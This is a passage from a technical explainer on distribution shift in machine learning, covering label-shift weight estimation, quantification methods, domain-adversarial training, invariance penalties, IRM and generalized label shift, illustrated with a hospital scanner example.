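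Weak classifiers magnify sampling error for the same reason. In Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the weights, the sampling terms shrink in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithms, but they are divided by the square of the smallest eigenvalue of C. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out that the weights can be arbitrarily bad when a small sample makes the estimated C nearly singular. They instead estimate the departure from no shift, θ = w − 1, with a penalty on large values, and apply only part of it:

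```
w = 1 + λθ,   with λ between 0 and 1
```

In the scanner example, λ = 0.5 would reduce the estimated prevalence from 33% to 27%, which happens to be closer to the truth. But Azizzadenesheli and colleagues choose λ to guard against sampling error. Their rule applies the weights in full once there are enough target cases, so a hospital with plenty of scans would get 33% again.

### Testing six methods under different shifts

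Estimating class frequencies in unlabelled data is its own research field, called quantification. Researchers have tested its methods almost entirely under label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tests six of them under other shifts as well.

| Method | Estimate of the share of positives |
|---|---|
| Classify and count (CC) | The share of cases that the classifier labels positive |
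| Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) | The average predicted probability |
| Adjusted classify and count (ACC) | CC, corrected with the source's true and false positive rates; the two-class form of BBSE |
| Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) | The same correction applied to average predicted probabilities |
| Distribution y-similarity (DyS) | The mixture of the source classes' scores that best matches the target scores |
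| SLD | The maximum-likelihood estimate described above |

CC and PCC make no allowance for new class frequencies. The other four all rely on the classes keeping their distributions.

González and colleagues estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of Amazon reviews of books and electronics. In each run, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the words in 5,000 reviews and applied the methods to test samples of about 500. They drew 50 test samples for each setting and repeated everything with ten training sets. The error is the absolute difference between the true and estimated shares.

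The paper simulates label shift by randomly drawing positive and negative reviews in new proportions. For covariate shift, it changes the mix of books and electronics but keeps the share of positive reviews the same. It also tests changing both together, which it calls "global mixed covariate shift". This is a mixed shift in the terms used here, because the new class proportions also change p(y|x).

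The errors below are in percentage points, for classifiers trained on sets with 50% positives.

| Change from training to test | CC | PCC | ACC | PACC | DyS | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Positives fall to 25% | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Electronics replaced by books | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Electronics replaced by books, positives fall to 25% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
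| Electronics replaced by books, positives rise to 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| Books replaced by electronics, positives fall to 25% | 19.4 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 12.4 |

Under label shift, the four adjusted methods are almost as accurate as they are without shift. In a separate experiment with larger changes, where the share of positives differed by 50 points between training and test, SLD's average error was below 3 points, compared with 16 or 17 for CC and PCC.

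The ranking reverses when only the kind of product changes. SLD has the largest error, 20 points, even though the share of positives is unchanged. PCC does best, as the theory of covariate shift predicts, but its error is still high at 6.5 points. Training data limited to electronics lacks many of the words that people use to praise a novel, so the classifier's probabilities are less reliable for books. Adjustment then increases the error, with ACC's error 1.4 times that of CC, about what the bias formula would give if t − f were 0.7.

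The results for mixed shift depend heavily on how much the mix of products changes. When the share of books differed by 50 points, the adjusted methods had errors of 2.0 to 3.8 points, compared with 7.0 to 12.2 for CC and PCC. In most of these settings, the classifier was trained on reviews of both kinds. This is good evidence that adjustment can still work when its assumptions are moderately violated, if the prevalence has changed.

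No method is dependable when the product changes completely. Across the three training prevalences tested, 12 settings combined a complete change of product with a change in the share of positives. SLD had the lowest error in five of them and the highest in three. Simple counting had the lowest error when books replaced electronics and positives fell from 50% to 25%, probably because two errors cancelled. A classifier trained at 50% tends to count too many positives when they become rarer, but this one also seems to have missed many favourable book reviews.

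González and colleagues produced a clearer case of such cancellation by varying the size of only one subgroup, favourable book reviews. This changed the distribution of positives but not that of negatives. They compare this to plankton surveys, where one species can multiply within a broader class. The four adjusted methods did worse than they did under label shift, while CC and PCC did better.

In that experiment, two thirds of the positives in the training data were book reviews. When the share of positives fell to 25%, all the remaining ones were electronics reviews. The classifier missed a larger share of these, which offset the tendency to count too many positives. González and colleagues call the improvement serendipitous and conclude that the more sophisticated adjustments can do harm when p(x|y) changes. They attribute SLD's instability to this kind of change, in which covariates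 and labels shift together within part of the population.

One experiment simulated concept shift by changing the number of stars at which a review counts as positive. The reviews stayed the same, with all five ratings equally common. Every method's error grew as the training and test definitions of "positive" diverged, and its rough size follows from the design. If everything above one star counts as positive in training but only five stars in the test, the true share of positives falls from 80% to 20%. Because the inputs have not changed, a method that works well without shift will still report about 80% and be wrong by about 60 percentage points.

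Here too, a bad method can look good when its errors partly cancel. In a variant with 50% positives in training and 75% in the test, PCC's error was about 15 points when the class definitions stayed the same, while SLD's was very small. Moving the training and test definitions apart in one direction reduced PCC's error, because the new mistakes partly cancelled its underestimate. A single success on a new population is therefore weak evidence that a method suits the shift.

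These experiments use one kind of text, one classifier and artificial shifts, so the error figures will not carry over to hospitals. But the failures do not depend on those details. As the bias formula predicts, they occur where the classifier's error rates on the target differ from those on the source.

### How much contamination the estimate can absorb

Real classes never stay exactly the same, so a useful method must tolerate small changes. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum-likelihood estimation does, in a particular sense. Suppose a share ε of the target cases comes from some arbitrary other distribution and the rest satisfy label shift. If the model's source probabilities are exact, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ)

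```
c × (total error in the class frequencies)² ≤ ε + [k log(n/k) + ξ] / n
```

The total error is the sum of the absolute errors over the k classes, and n is the number of unlabelled target cases. The constant c depends on how distinct the classes are. Contamination affects the bound only through its share. The same bound holds for outliers, with ε as their share of the cases.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With two classes and 1,000 patients, k log(n/k)/n is about 0.012, so contamination well below 1% adds little to the bound. With 100,000 patients, the term is about 0.0002, and contamination of 1% is much larger. Lecestre describes the estimator as robust while ε is small compared with this term, so as the sample grows, less contamination is needed to become the main source of error.

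The guarantee is also loose because it bounds the squared error, so contamination of 1% allows a total error of about 0.1 even before dividing by the square root of c. The actual error can be much smaller. Suppose faulty equipment makes 5% of scans positive regardless of the patient, and the old rates and a prevalence of 20% hold for everyone else. Then 35.4% of patients test positive and the estimate is 25.7%. Collecting more scans does not remove this error of nearly 6 points.

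Lecestre's bound has a further term for error in the source probabilities, multiplied by the largest class weight. A model with poor probabilities for a rare disease is therefore riskier to use when that disease becomes common.

### Confidence intervals that narrow around the wrong answer

A hospital that worries about its estimate may compute a confidence interval. In the scanner example, if we treat the source rates as known, a typical 95% interval looks like this:

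| Unlabelled target patients | Typical interval for prevalence (truth 20%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17% to 49% |
| 1,000 | 28% to 38% |
| 10,000 | 32% to 35% |

With 100 patients, the interval is wide enough to include the true value about 63% of the time. With 1,000, it almost never does. The extra patients make the estimate of the positive-test rate more precise, but they don't reduce the bias, which doesn't depend on sample size. As n grows, BBSE converges to the wrong value because the equation it solves no longer describes the target.

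Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show the same effect in prediction sets, or lists of plausible labels. Their method computes an interval for every entry of C and every entry of μ. It then keeps all the weights that are compatible with some choice of values inside those intervals:

```
C_upper w ≥ μ_lower,   C_lower w ≤ μ_upper,   w ≥ 0
```

Each prediction set allows for the least favourable weights in this region. If label shift holds, the region has a finite-sample guarantee, so the sets include the true label often enough even when the weights are uncertain.

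Li and colleagues tested what happens when the classes themselves change, using five classes of simulated points, each with a bell-shaped distribution in two dimensions. In the target, they changed the class frequencies and multiplied the covariance of every class by 1.2, which spreads the points about 10% further from their class centres. The lists were supposed to include the true class 90% of the time.

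| Sample size | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class weights | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| BBSE weights | 86.6% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Confidence region | 91.3% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 87.5% |

Even the true class weights miss the 90% requirement at every sample size. They correct how often each class occurs, but the points within each class have also moved outwards, where the classifier confuses classes more often. No set of class weights can account for that movement. When Li and colleagues left the covariance unchanged, the true weights gave almost exactly 90%.

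The confidence region meets the requirement with 50 or 500 cases, but only because it is wide. With little data, the least favourable weights are far from the true ones, which makes the lists longer. At 50 cases they average about 1.84 classes, against 1.62 with the true weights. The extra entries happen to catch some of the errors that the change in the classes causes. As the region narrows, the lists get shorter and coverage falls towards the level of BBSE. The method could therefore succeed in a hospital's small pilot and fail after the hospital collects more data.

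Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in street photographs. They trained classifiers on objects photographed in Singapore, such as cars, barriers and pedestrians, and applied them in Boston, where trailers were about 26 times as common. Coverage stayed below 90% even with class weights calculated from the actual labels in both cities, but stayed above 90% with the confidence regions. They say that the label shift assumption probably does not hold between the two cities and that the regions compensate for part of the violation.

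The second hospital would learn more from a modest number of diagnoses than from thousands of further scans. Diagnosing about 35 randomly chosen patients with positive scans would usually be enough to reject the adjusted risk of 0.67. If the hospital also remeasured the scanner's false positive rate on diagnosed patients and found the new value of 30%, the original formula would give the correct prevalence, (0.40 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20.

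## Invariance penalties that assume the wrong shift

When a new scanner changes the data, a hospital might want a model that ignores the differences between the new scans and the old ones. An invariance penalty on the representation z can remove the scanner's effect, but it can also remove information about the disease, and the hospital cannot tell which has happened without labels for the new scans.

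### How domain-adversarial training works

The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). It consists of an encoder, a label predictor and a domain classifier. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes z for some labelled source cases and some unlabelled target cases.
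2. From z, the label predictor predicts the labels of the source cases, and the domain classifier predicts whether each case came from the source or the target.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the label predictor and the domain classifier so that each makes better predictions.
4. It adjusts the encoder so that the label predictor does better and the domain classifier does worse.

All four steps follow from one objective:

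```
E = (label loss on source) − λ × (domain loss on source + domain loss on target)
```

The encoder and the label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ganin and colleagues implement these opposing objectives with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. This layer passes z forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so ordinary software can train the whole network.

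In the first hospital example, 32% of source patients and 50% of target patients test positive. With equal numbers from each hospital, a domain classifier that uses only the test result can identify the correct hospital 59% of the time. The penalty pushes this accuracy towards 50%.

Ganin and colleagues justify the method with a bound from earlier theory. Apart from sampling terms, it is

```
target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains
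               + lowest combined error of any single classifier
```

Training reduces the first two terms. The third is the sum of the source and target errors of the single classifier that does best on both domains together, and measuring it requires target labels.

The method can work well. In one test by Ganin and colleagues, the source was two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified part of the target, but DANN classified every point correctly. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results on handwritten digits, with photographs as backgrounds in the target images. Training on the source alone gave over 55% accuracy on the target, and methods that also used unlabelled target images gave over 80%. In both tests, the classes were about as common in the target as in the source.

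### When prevalence differs

Suppose 20% of patients are ill at the first hospital and 50% at the second, and the penalty makes the model predict illness equally often at both. Let q be the share of patients it calls ill. The difference between q and the true prevalence equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives, so it cannot exceed the error rate, which is their sum. Therefore

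```
source error ≥ |q − 0.20|
target error ≥ |0.50 − q|
source error + target error ≥ 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30
```

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this result for any two groups with different rates of the outcome, regardless of the encoder or the amount of data. If the model's error at the first hospital is 2%, its error at the second must be at least 28%. Even a perfect test would not help, because a model that followed it would classify 20% of patients as ill at one hospital and 50% at the other, which the penalty forbids.

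The hospital example has only one binary test, and the two hospitals have different rates of positive results, so the only representation with the same distribution at both is one that ignores the test. A model trained on source labels would then predict a 20% risk for every patient. The table shows its excess Brier score under the three explanations considered earlier.

| True shift | No correction | Penalty fully enforced |
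|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0 | 0.055 |
| Label shift | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| Mixed shift | 0.020 | 0.015 |

The penalty does worse than no correction under both pure shifts. It does slightly better under the mixed shift, but only because the true prevalence there happens to be 17.9%, close to the 20% that the model predicts for everyone.

Training rarely achieves an exact match. Zhao and Gordon show that the combined error must then be at least the difference in prevalence minus the difference in predicted rates. If the model called 20% of patients ill at the first hospital and 40% at the second, the minimum combined error would fall from 30% to 10%.

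They also measured the harm using US census records, with men and women as the two groups. The task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women.

| Strength of the penalty | Error for men plus error for women | Difference in predicted rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
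| 50 | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Raising the penalty's strength to 5 removed most of the difference in predicted rates and added only 2 points to the combined error. Raising it to 50 added another 6.5 points and made the rates barely more similar. The theoretical minimum rises by only 0.4 points between strengths 5 and 50, so it does not explain most of that increase. An overly strong penalty can evidently harm a model in other ways too.

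### The Jensen–Shannon bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, state a related bound in terms of z, which is what the penalty acts on. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is the average of their KL divergences from the midpoint between them. Its square root, d_JS, is a distance. For two classes,

```
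source error + target error ≥ ½ [ d_JS(p_s(y), p_t(y)) − d_JS(p_s(z), p_t(z)) ]²

provided that d_JS(p_s(y), p_t(y)) ≥ d_JS(p_s(z), p_t(z))
```

The condition requires the class frequencies to differ at least as much as the representations do. The bound is much weaker than the one from the simple argument above. For prevalences of 20% and 50% and a perfect match in z, it gives a minimum combined error of 3.7%, while the simple argument gives 30%. Zhao and colleagues show that the bound also holds if the source and target have separate encoders.

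*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes under the same condition. It also extends the bound to conditional domain-adversarial networks, whose domain classifier takes as input the representation combined with the model's predicted class probabilities. Conditioning on predicted labels therefore does not avoid the problem, but weighting the source classes to match the target's class frequencies before alignment can.

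Both groups draw conclusions that go further than the theorem. Zhao and colleagues write that if class frequencies differ significantly, reducing the source error and the difference in z "will only increase the target error". But the theorem only sets a minimum, and the actual error may be far above it. If a model starts with a target error of 45%, alignment could reduce it to 20% without violating a minimum of 3.7%. The minimum also doesn't show that the penalty made a model worse. Under label shift in the hospital example, the uncorrected classifier is wrong for 20% of patients at each hospital, so its two error rates already add up to more than 30%. The bound also allows low error at both sites if z still differs between them about as much as the class frequencies do.

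Experiments on three collections of digit images fit this more moderate reading. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of source and target datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. They attribute the fall to the difference in class frequencies, but none of the four runs had matched frequencies for comparison, so other effects of long training may have contributed. A hospital without target labels could not see the peak, so it would not know when to stop training.

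### Aligned representations with the wrong labels

Equal prevalence makes these lower bounds zero, but alignment can still be unsafe, as in an example from Johansson and colleagues, restated with two blood markers. Each marker is high in half of the patients at both hospitals, and a patient is ill exactly when marker B is high. At the first hospital, every patient has exactly one high marker. At the second, every patient has either both markers high or both low.

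Suppose the encoder can keep only one marker. Whichever it keeps, z has the same distribution at both hospitals, and the model can predict perfectly at the first hospital.

| Marker kept | Rule learned at the first hospital | Error at the first hospital | Error at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Ill if B is high | 0% | 0% |
| A | Ill if A is low | 0% | 100% |

Both rules score equally well on the training objective, so the available data give no reason to prefer the right one. The published formulas give the same cut-off rule for both features, but one of them needs the opposite sign. When x includes both markers, this is a pure covariate shift, because B determines illness everywhere. It stops being one when z includes only A, for the same reason that dropping severity destroyed covariate shift in the referral example.

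With both markers available, the third term of Ganin and colleagues' bound is zero, because a single classifier can classify every patient correctly. With only marker A, the term rises to 100%, because any rule that classifies a kind of patient correctly at one hospital misclassifies that kind at the other. Training reduced the two measurable terms but may have raised this one. Zhao and colleagues construct a similar example, in which the encoder shifts source and target points onto the same interval but with their labels reversed.

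The data cannot settle the matter because the second hospital's combinations of markers never occur at the first. But alignment can also do harm when the source covers every kind of target case. Johansson and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits by keeping all ten in the source and removing more and more of them from the target. Ordinary training on the source should do well in this setting, since every kind of target image is familiar, but DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed digits. When the target images also had photographic backgrounds, DANN helped while few digits were missing, but as more were removed it came to do no better than ordinary training.

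To find out what had gone wrong, they kept DANN's encoder fixed and trained a new label predictor on target labels. It did almost as well as a model trained entirely on target labels. The encoder had therefore kept most of the information needed to recognise the digits, but the original label predictor assigned many of them to the wrong classes. A plausible reason is that when the target has no zeros, the encoder can match the full distribution of z only by mapping some other digits to where the source zeros are. A hospital in this position might be able to fix its model by retraining only the label predictor on target labels.

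### Which independence to require

Conditioning on the label is sometimes the right remedy and sometimes a mistake. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive when each penalty is appropriate from the causes behind the data. They consider a nuisance variable, written with a capital Z, which may affect the inputs but should not affect the prediction. It might be the type of scanner. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if changing Z, with everything else left alone, would never change its output:

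```
f(X(Z = a)) = f(X(Z = b))   for all values a and b
```

This condition can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe how the same scan would have looked from a machine the hospital did not use. Veitch and colleagues prove what the condition implies for observed data. The implications depend on whether the inputs cause the label and on why Z and the label are associated. Z and the label may share an unrecorded common cause, or the data may include only cases that were selected based on both.

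| Direction | Association between Z and the label | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | Common cause, selection or both | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| The inputs cause the label | Possibly a common cause, but no selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| The inputs cause the label | Possibly selection, but no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

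"Purely spurious" here means that once we know Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

A portable scanner illustrates the first row. Suppose doctors use it for patients who are too ill to move, so 50% of its patients have the disease, compared with 20% on the fixed scanner. If the model gives a positive result for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it on both machines, its prediction is independent of the scanner within each class. But overall, 50% of patients on the portable scanner test positive, compared with 32% on the fixed one. A penalty on that difference would penalize the model for reflecting a real difference in how common the disease is.

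The second row reverses the conclusion. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. Book reviews may be more positive than other reviews, and book buyers may also be quicker to vote reviews helpful. A prediction based on writing quality can then be independent of sentiment overall. But among reviews with many votes, the positive ones may be less well written on average, because more of them got their votes from generous book buyers. Requiring independence within each class would therefore rule out a predictor that is invariant.

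The penalties use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The marginal penalty compares predictions across values of Z, and the conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label. A model that satisfies the right penalty may still not be counterfactually invariant, because the independence that the penalty encourages is necessary but not sufficient.

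Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties with BERT, a language model they trained further to classify text. In the first experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews according to an artificial Z, then switched the alteration and counted how often the predicted rating changed. A rating causes the text that explains it, so the conditional penalty matches this causal direction. It reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty's best result was 2.8%, and it badly reduced accuracy when it was strong enough to give good invariance.

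The other experiments used more natural nuisances:

| Task and nuisance | Matching penalty | Result with the matching penalty | Result with the other penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a product is tagged as clothing; sentiment | Conditional | Less sensitive to swapped adjectives, more accurate under new associations | More sensitive to swapped adjectives than without a penalty |
| Whether readers found a review helpful; sentiment | Marginal | Less sensitive to swapped adjectives, more accurate under new associations | Less robust to new associations than with the matching penalty |
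| Whether one sentence contradicts another; negation words such as "not" | Conditional | Much higher accuracy in the worst group, with a small loss overall | No improvement on the model without a penalty |

Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance when the association between sentiment and helpfulness reversed strongly. The matching penalties prevented much of this loss but reduced accuracy somewhat on data like the training set. The sentence experiment is the most convincing because its association arose naturally when people wrote the sentences. In the helpfulness experiment, Veitch and colleagues created the association by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, so the data fit the theory by design.

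These results do not carry over directly to the second hospital. Veitch and colleagues guarantee performance only on targets with the same causal structure and class frequencies. Under label shift, a conditional penalty would let the model keep using the test, but the model's prior would still need adjusting for the higher prevalence. Z also differs from DANN's source-or-target label, because both values of Z must occur in the labelled training data. A hospital could therefore use the method if its records included both portable and fixed scans, but not if it had just bought its first portable scanner.

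### One predictor for every training hospital

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), does not require z to have the same distribution anywhere. It uses labelled data from several training environments, such as different hospitals, and requires one predictor h to be the best possible for z in all of them:

```
minimise over g and h:   Σ_e R_e(h(g(x)))
subject to:              h is the best predictor from g(x) in every environment e
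```

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. For losses such as the Brier score, the best prediction from z is the probability of the label given z. The constraint therefore requires p(y|z) to be the same across training environments, at least for values of z that occur in more than one. IRM assumes a form of covariate shift in the representation, whereas the conditional penalties assume a form of label shift.

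To see what the method can gain, suppose half of the patients at each of two training hospitals have the disease. A clinical finding agrees with the true diagnosis in 75% of patients at both hospitals. Staff often move patients once they suspect the disease, so the ward code also tends to agree with the diagnosis, in 90% of patients at one hospital and 80% at the other. We assume errors in the finding and the ward code are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.

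| | Training hospitals, on average | New hospital where the code agrees in 85% | New hospital where the code agrees in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, which follows the ward code | 85% correct | 85% correct | 10% correct |
| IRM, which keeps only the finding | 75% correct | 75% correct | 75% correct |

The ward code violates the constraint because the risk for a given code differs between the training hospitals. Dropping it lowers performance by 10 points at hospitals where the code still works, but prevents a severe failure at hospitals where it doesn't.

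The benefit disappears if the code agrees in 90% of patients at both training hospitals, because the training data then contain no evidence that it is unreliable. Like input weighting, IRM adds little when p(y|x) is the same everywhere and the model is flexible enough to learn it. A hospital with only one source population cannot use IRM.

Differences in prevalence among the training hospitals cause a more serious problem. Suppose two hospitals use the same binary test, but prevalence is 20% at one and 50% at the other. The risk after a positive result is then 0.50 at the first and 0.80 at the second, so a representation that keeps the result violates IRM's constraint. A representation that ignores the result also violates it, because the average risks differ. No representation of the test satisfies IRM, even though the test works equally well at both hospitals. Veitch and colleagues likewise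 note that their approach can give invariant performance when the label causes the inputs, whereas IRM's formulation rules this out.

The exact constraint is hard to optimise, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. If the encoder's output is the log-odds of illness, the penalty checks whether multiplying that output by a number w could reduce the loss in any environment:

```
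Σ_e R_e(g) + λ Σ_e [ slope of R_e(w · g) with respect to w, at w = 1 ]²
```

This requirement is much weaker than the original. A model that gives every patient a risk of 50% has log-odds of zero, and multiplying zero by w changes nothing, so the model satisfies the penalty exactly. This is true even at a hospital where 20% of patients are ill and 50% is not the best constant prediction.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance and do worse in new environments than ordinary training, even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples. This can happen even with unlimited data, and the paper also finds the method extremely fragile to sampling error. When the method finds the right invariance, it can still choose a suboptimal predictor.

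IRM's theoretical guarantees are also limited. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that IRM can recover the invariant predictor when the representation is linear, but the general theorem needs a number of environments that grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. Two environments were often enough in the paper's experiments. The paper has no comparable proof for nonlinear models, which include nearly all neural networks.

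*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows how a flexible model can evade related penalties that compare error rates across environments. If a predictor agrees with the best invariant one on all but a share p of the training cases, its error rate can vary between environments only because of that share, so the variance of the error rates is at most p²/4. With p at 1%, this is 0.000025, so the penalty would barely increase. But the predictor can treat the remaining 1% in any way, and those cases may become common at a new hospital.

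A recent alternative is to decide separately how much weight to give each part of the representation. *Beyond Invariance* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits z into factors and replaces one factor at a time with values from similar cases in another environment. The method removes a factor if the prediction barely changes, keeps it if the change is substantial and about equally large between different pairs of environments, and otherwise gives it less weight. Its accuracy under shift was higher than that of the best competitor with reported results on two collections of videos, by 1.5 points on MOSI and 1.7 points on MOSEI.

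These are the developers' own tests. The procedure can miss concept shift because it measures how much each factor changes the model's predictions without checking those predictions against the labels in each environment. If a finding has the same influence on the model everywhere but indicates illness at only one hospital, the procedure could classify it as stable and keep it.

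## Generalized label shift: stable classes in a learned representation

Suppose the second hospital's new scanner produces brighter images. Scans of both ill and healthy patients then look different from those at the first hospital, so label shift does not hold for the raw images. But the contrast between a lesion and the surrounding tissue may have the same distribution at both hospitals among ill patients, and likewise among healthy patients. If so, a model that uses only this contrast has the same error rates within each class at both hospitals, and prior adjustment is valid for its predictions.

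Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this assumption generalized label shift (GLS). A representation z = g(x) satisfies it if

```
p_s(z|y) = p_t(z|y)   for every class y
```

When the encoder g leaves the inputs unchanged, GLS is ordinary label shift. Otherwise, GLS does not restrict what g discards. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, whose images differ between the MNIST and USPS collections but whose outlines may look much the same. They add that a separate encoder for each collection can make GLS easier to achieve.

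If the inputs fully determine the label, the correct label is a representation that satisfies GLS, no matter how much the class frequencies differ between domains. DANN's penalty rules out this representation whenever the frequencies differ.

GLS does not help with the scanner in the earlier example, which gave a positive result for 30% of healthy patients instead of 20%. If the model receives only that result, any representation that satisfies GLS must discard it.

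### From stable classes to low error

Tachet des Combes and colleagues first limit how much a classifier's error can change between source and target, whether or not GLS holds:

```
|source error − target error| ≤ D × B + 2(k − 1) × Δ
```

Here k is the number of classes, and D is the sum of the absolute changes in their frequencies. B is the model's source error rate on its worst class. The paper calls B the balanced error rate, a term that usually means the average error rate over classes. Δ is the largest change in the rate at which the model mistakes one class for another.

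For the first hospital's test, B is 20%. A rise in prevalence from 20% to 50% gives D = 0.60, so if the test works equally well at both hospitals, its error can change by at most 12 percentage points. The error actually stays at 20%. With the scanner that gives more false positives, prevalence is unchanged but Δ is 0.10, so the error can change by at most 20 points. It rises by 8 points, from 20% to 28%.

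A hospital can reduce B by training on source labels, but it cannot measure Δ without target labels. GLS makes Δ zero and leads to a simpler bound:

```
source error + target error ≤ 2B
```

Under GLS, each class has the same error rate at both hospitals. A hospital's overall error is the average of these rates, weighted by its class frequencies, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The target error alone is therefore at most B, however common the disease becomes.

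GLS guarantees low error only when B is also small. A constant z satisfies GLS, but a model that uses it and calls everyone healthy is wrong about every ill patient, so B is 100% and the bound is useless. Training on source labels rules out a constant z, but it does not rule out a representation that predicts well at the first hospital and violates GLS at the second.

### Matching a weighted source to the target

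Without target labels, nobody can compare p(z|y) between hospitals directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore derive a condition on the whole distribution of z, using the class weights w_y = p_t(y)/p_s(y):

```
p_t(z) = Σ_y w_y p_s(z, y)
```

Every representation that satisfies GLS meets this condition. In the hospital example under label shift, the class weights found earlier raise the source's share of positive tests from 32% to 50%, the same as the target's. DANN instead trains the representation so that the target matches the unweighted source.

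A representation can meet the condition and still violate GLS, as marker A in the previous section does. Half of the patients at each hospital were ill, so both class weights are 1 and the weighted source matches the target exactly. But the model misdiagnoses every patient at the second hospital.

The paper proves that matching is sufficient if the classes form separate clusters, meaning that the possible values of z divide into one region per class and every case falls in its class's region in both source and target. Marker A fails this condition because ill patients at the second hospital fall in the region that healthy patients occupy at the first. Only target labels can reveal this, so anyone who relies on the condition is assuming much of what the hospital wants to know.

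A further theorem allows for imperfect clusters:

```
largest change in p(z|y) ≤ [ w_max × source error + target error + √(8 × JS) ] / p_min
```

The change is the largest difference in the probability of any set of values of z. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weighted source and the target, w_max is the largest class weight, and p_min is the frequency of the rarest target class. If the source error, JS and the target error are all zero, GLS holds. But the target error appears on the right-hand side, so a hospital cannot use the theorem to show that it is low. A rare class also weakens the bound, since a frequency of 5% multiplies the numerator by 20.

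### The training loop

If GLS holds, the class weights follow from the same equation as in BBSE, with predictions made from z. Inverting an estimated confusion matrix can give unstable or negative weights, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve a quadratic program instead:

```
minimise  ½ ‖μ − Cw‖²   subject to   w ≥ 0  and  Σ_y w_y p_s(y) = 1
```

As before, C is the source confusion matrix and μ holds the frequencies of predicted labels in the target. Training then goes as follows:

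1. Set every class weight to 1.
2. Train the domain classifier to tell the weighted source from the target, and train the encoder to make this harder.
3. At the same time, train the encoder and the label predictor on source labels, counting every class equally so that training reduces errors in rare classes too.
4. During the same pass through the data, collect the model's average predictions to estimate C and μ.
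5. Solve the quadratic program, and take the average of its solution and the old weights as the new weights.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Solving the program takes a negligible amount of time because its size depends only on the number of classes.

The third step counts the classes equally, which fits the model's probabilities to a population where half of the patients are ill. For the binary test, that gives a risk of 0.80 after a positive result. This is correct at the second hospital under label shift, where prevalence is 50%. At any other prevalence, anyone who needs risks rather than labels would still have to apply prior adjustment to the model's output.

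### Results with three adaptation methods

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added class weights to DANN, to its conditional version CDAN, and to joint adaptation networks (JAN), which compare layers of the network using a kernel distance instead of a domain classifier. They tested the weighted versions, IWDAN, IWCDAN and IWJAN, on 21 tasks from four collections. Two tasks transfer between MNIST and USPS digits, one transfers from computer-generated images to photographs (VisDA), and 18 transfer between different kinds of pictures of office and household objects (Office-31 and Office-Home).

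The class frequencies in the original collections are fairly similar. To create a larger mismatch, the researchers kept only 30% of the source images in the first half of the classes. The table shows how many points of target accuracy the weights added, on average over five runs.

| Collection | DANN, original / mismatched | CDAN, original / mismatched | JAN, original / mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
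| Digits | 1.8 / 9.3 | 0.2 / 5.0 | Not tested |
| VisDA | 1.6 / 7.3 | 0.9 / 5.6 | 0.6 / 6.5 |
| Office-31 | 1.2 / 6.4 | 0.1 / 2.3 | 0.2 / 4.4 |
| Office-Home | 2.7 / 5.8 | 1.1 / 5.0 | 0.2 / 2.0 |

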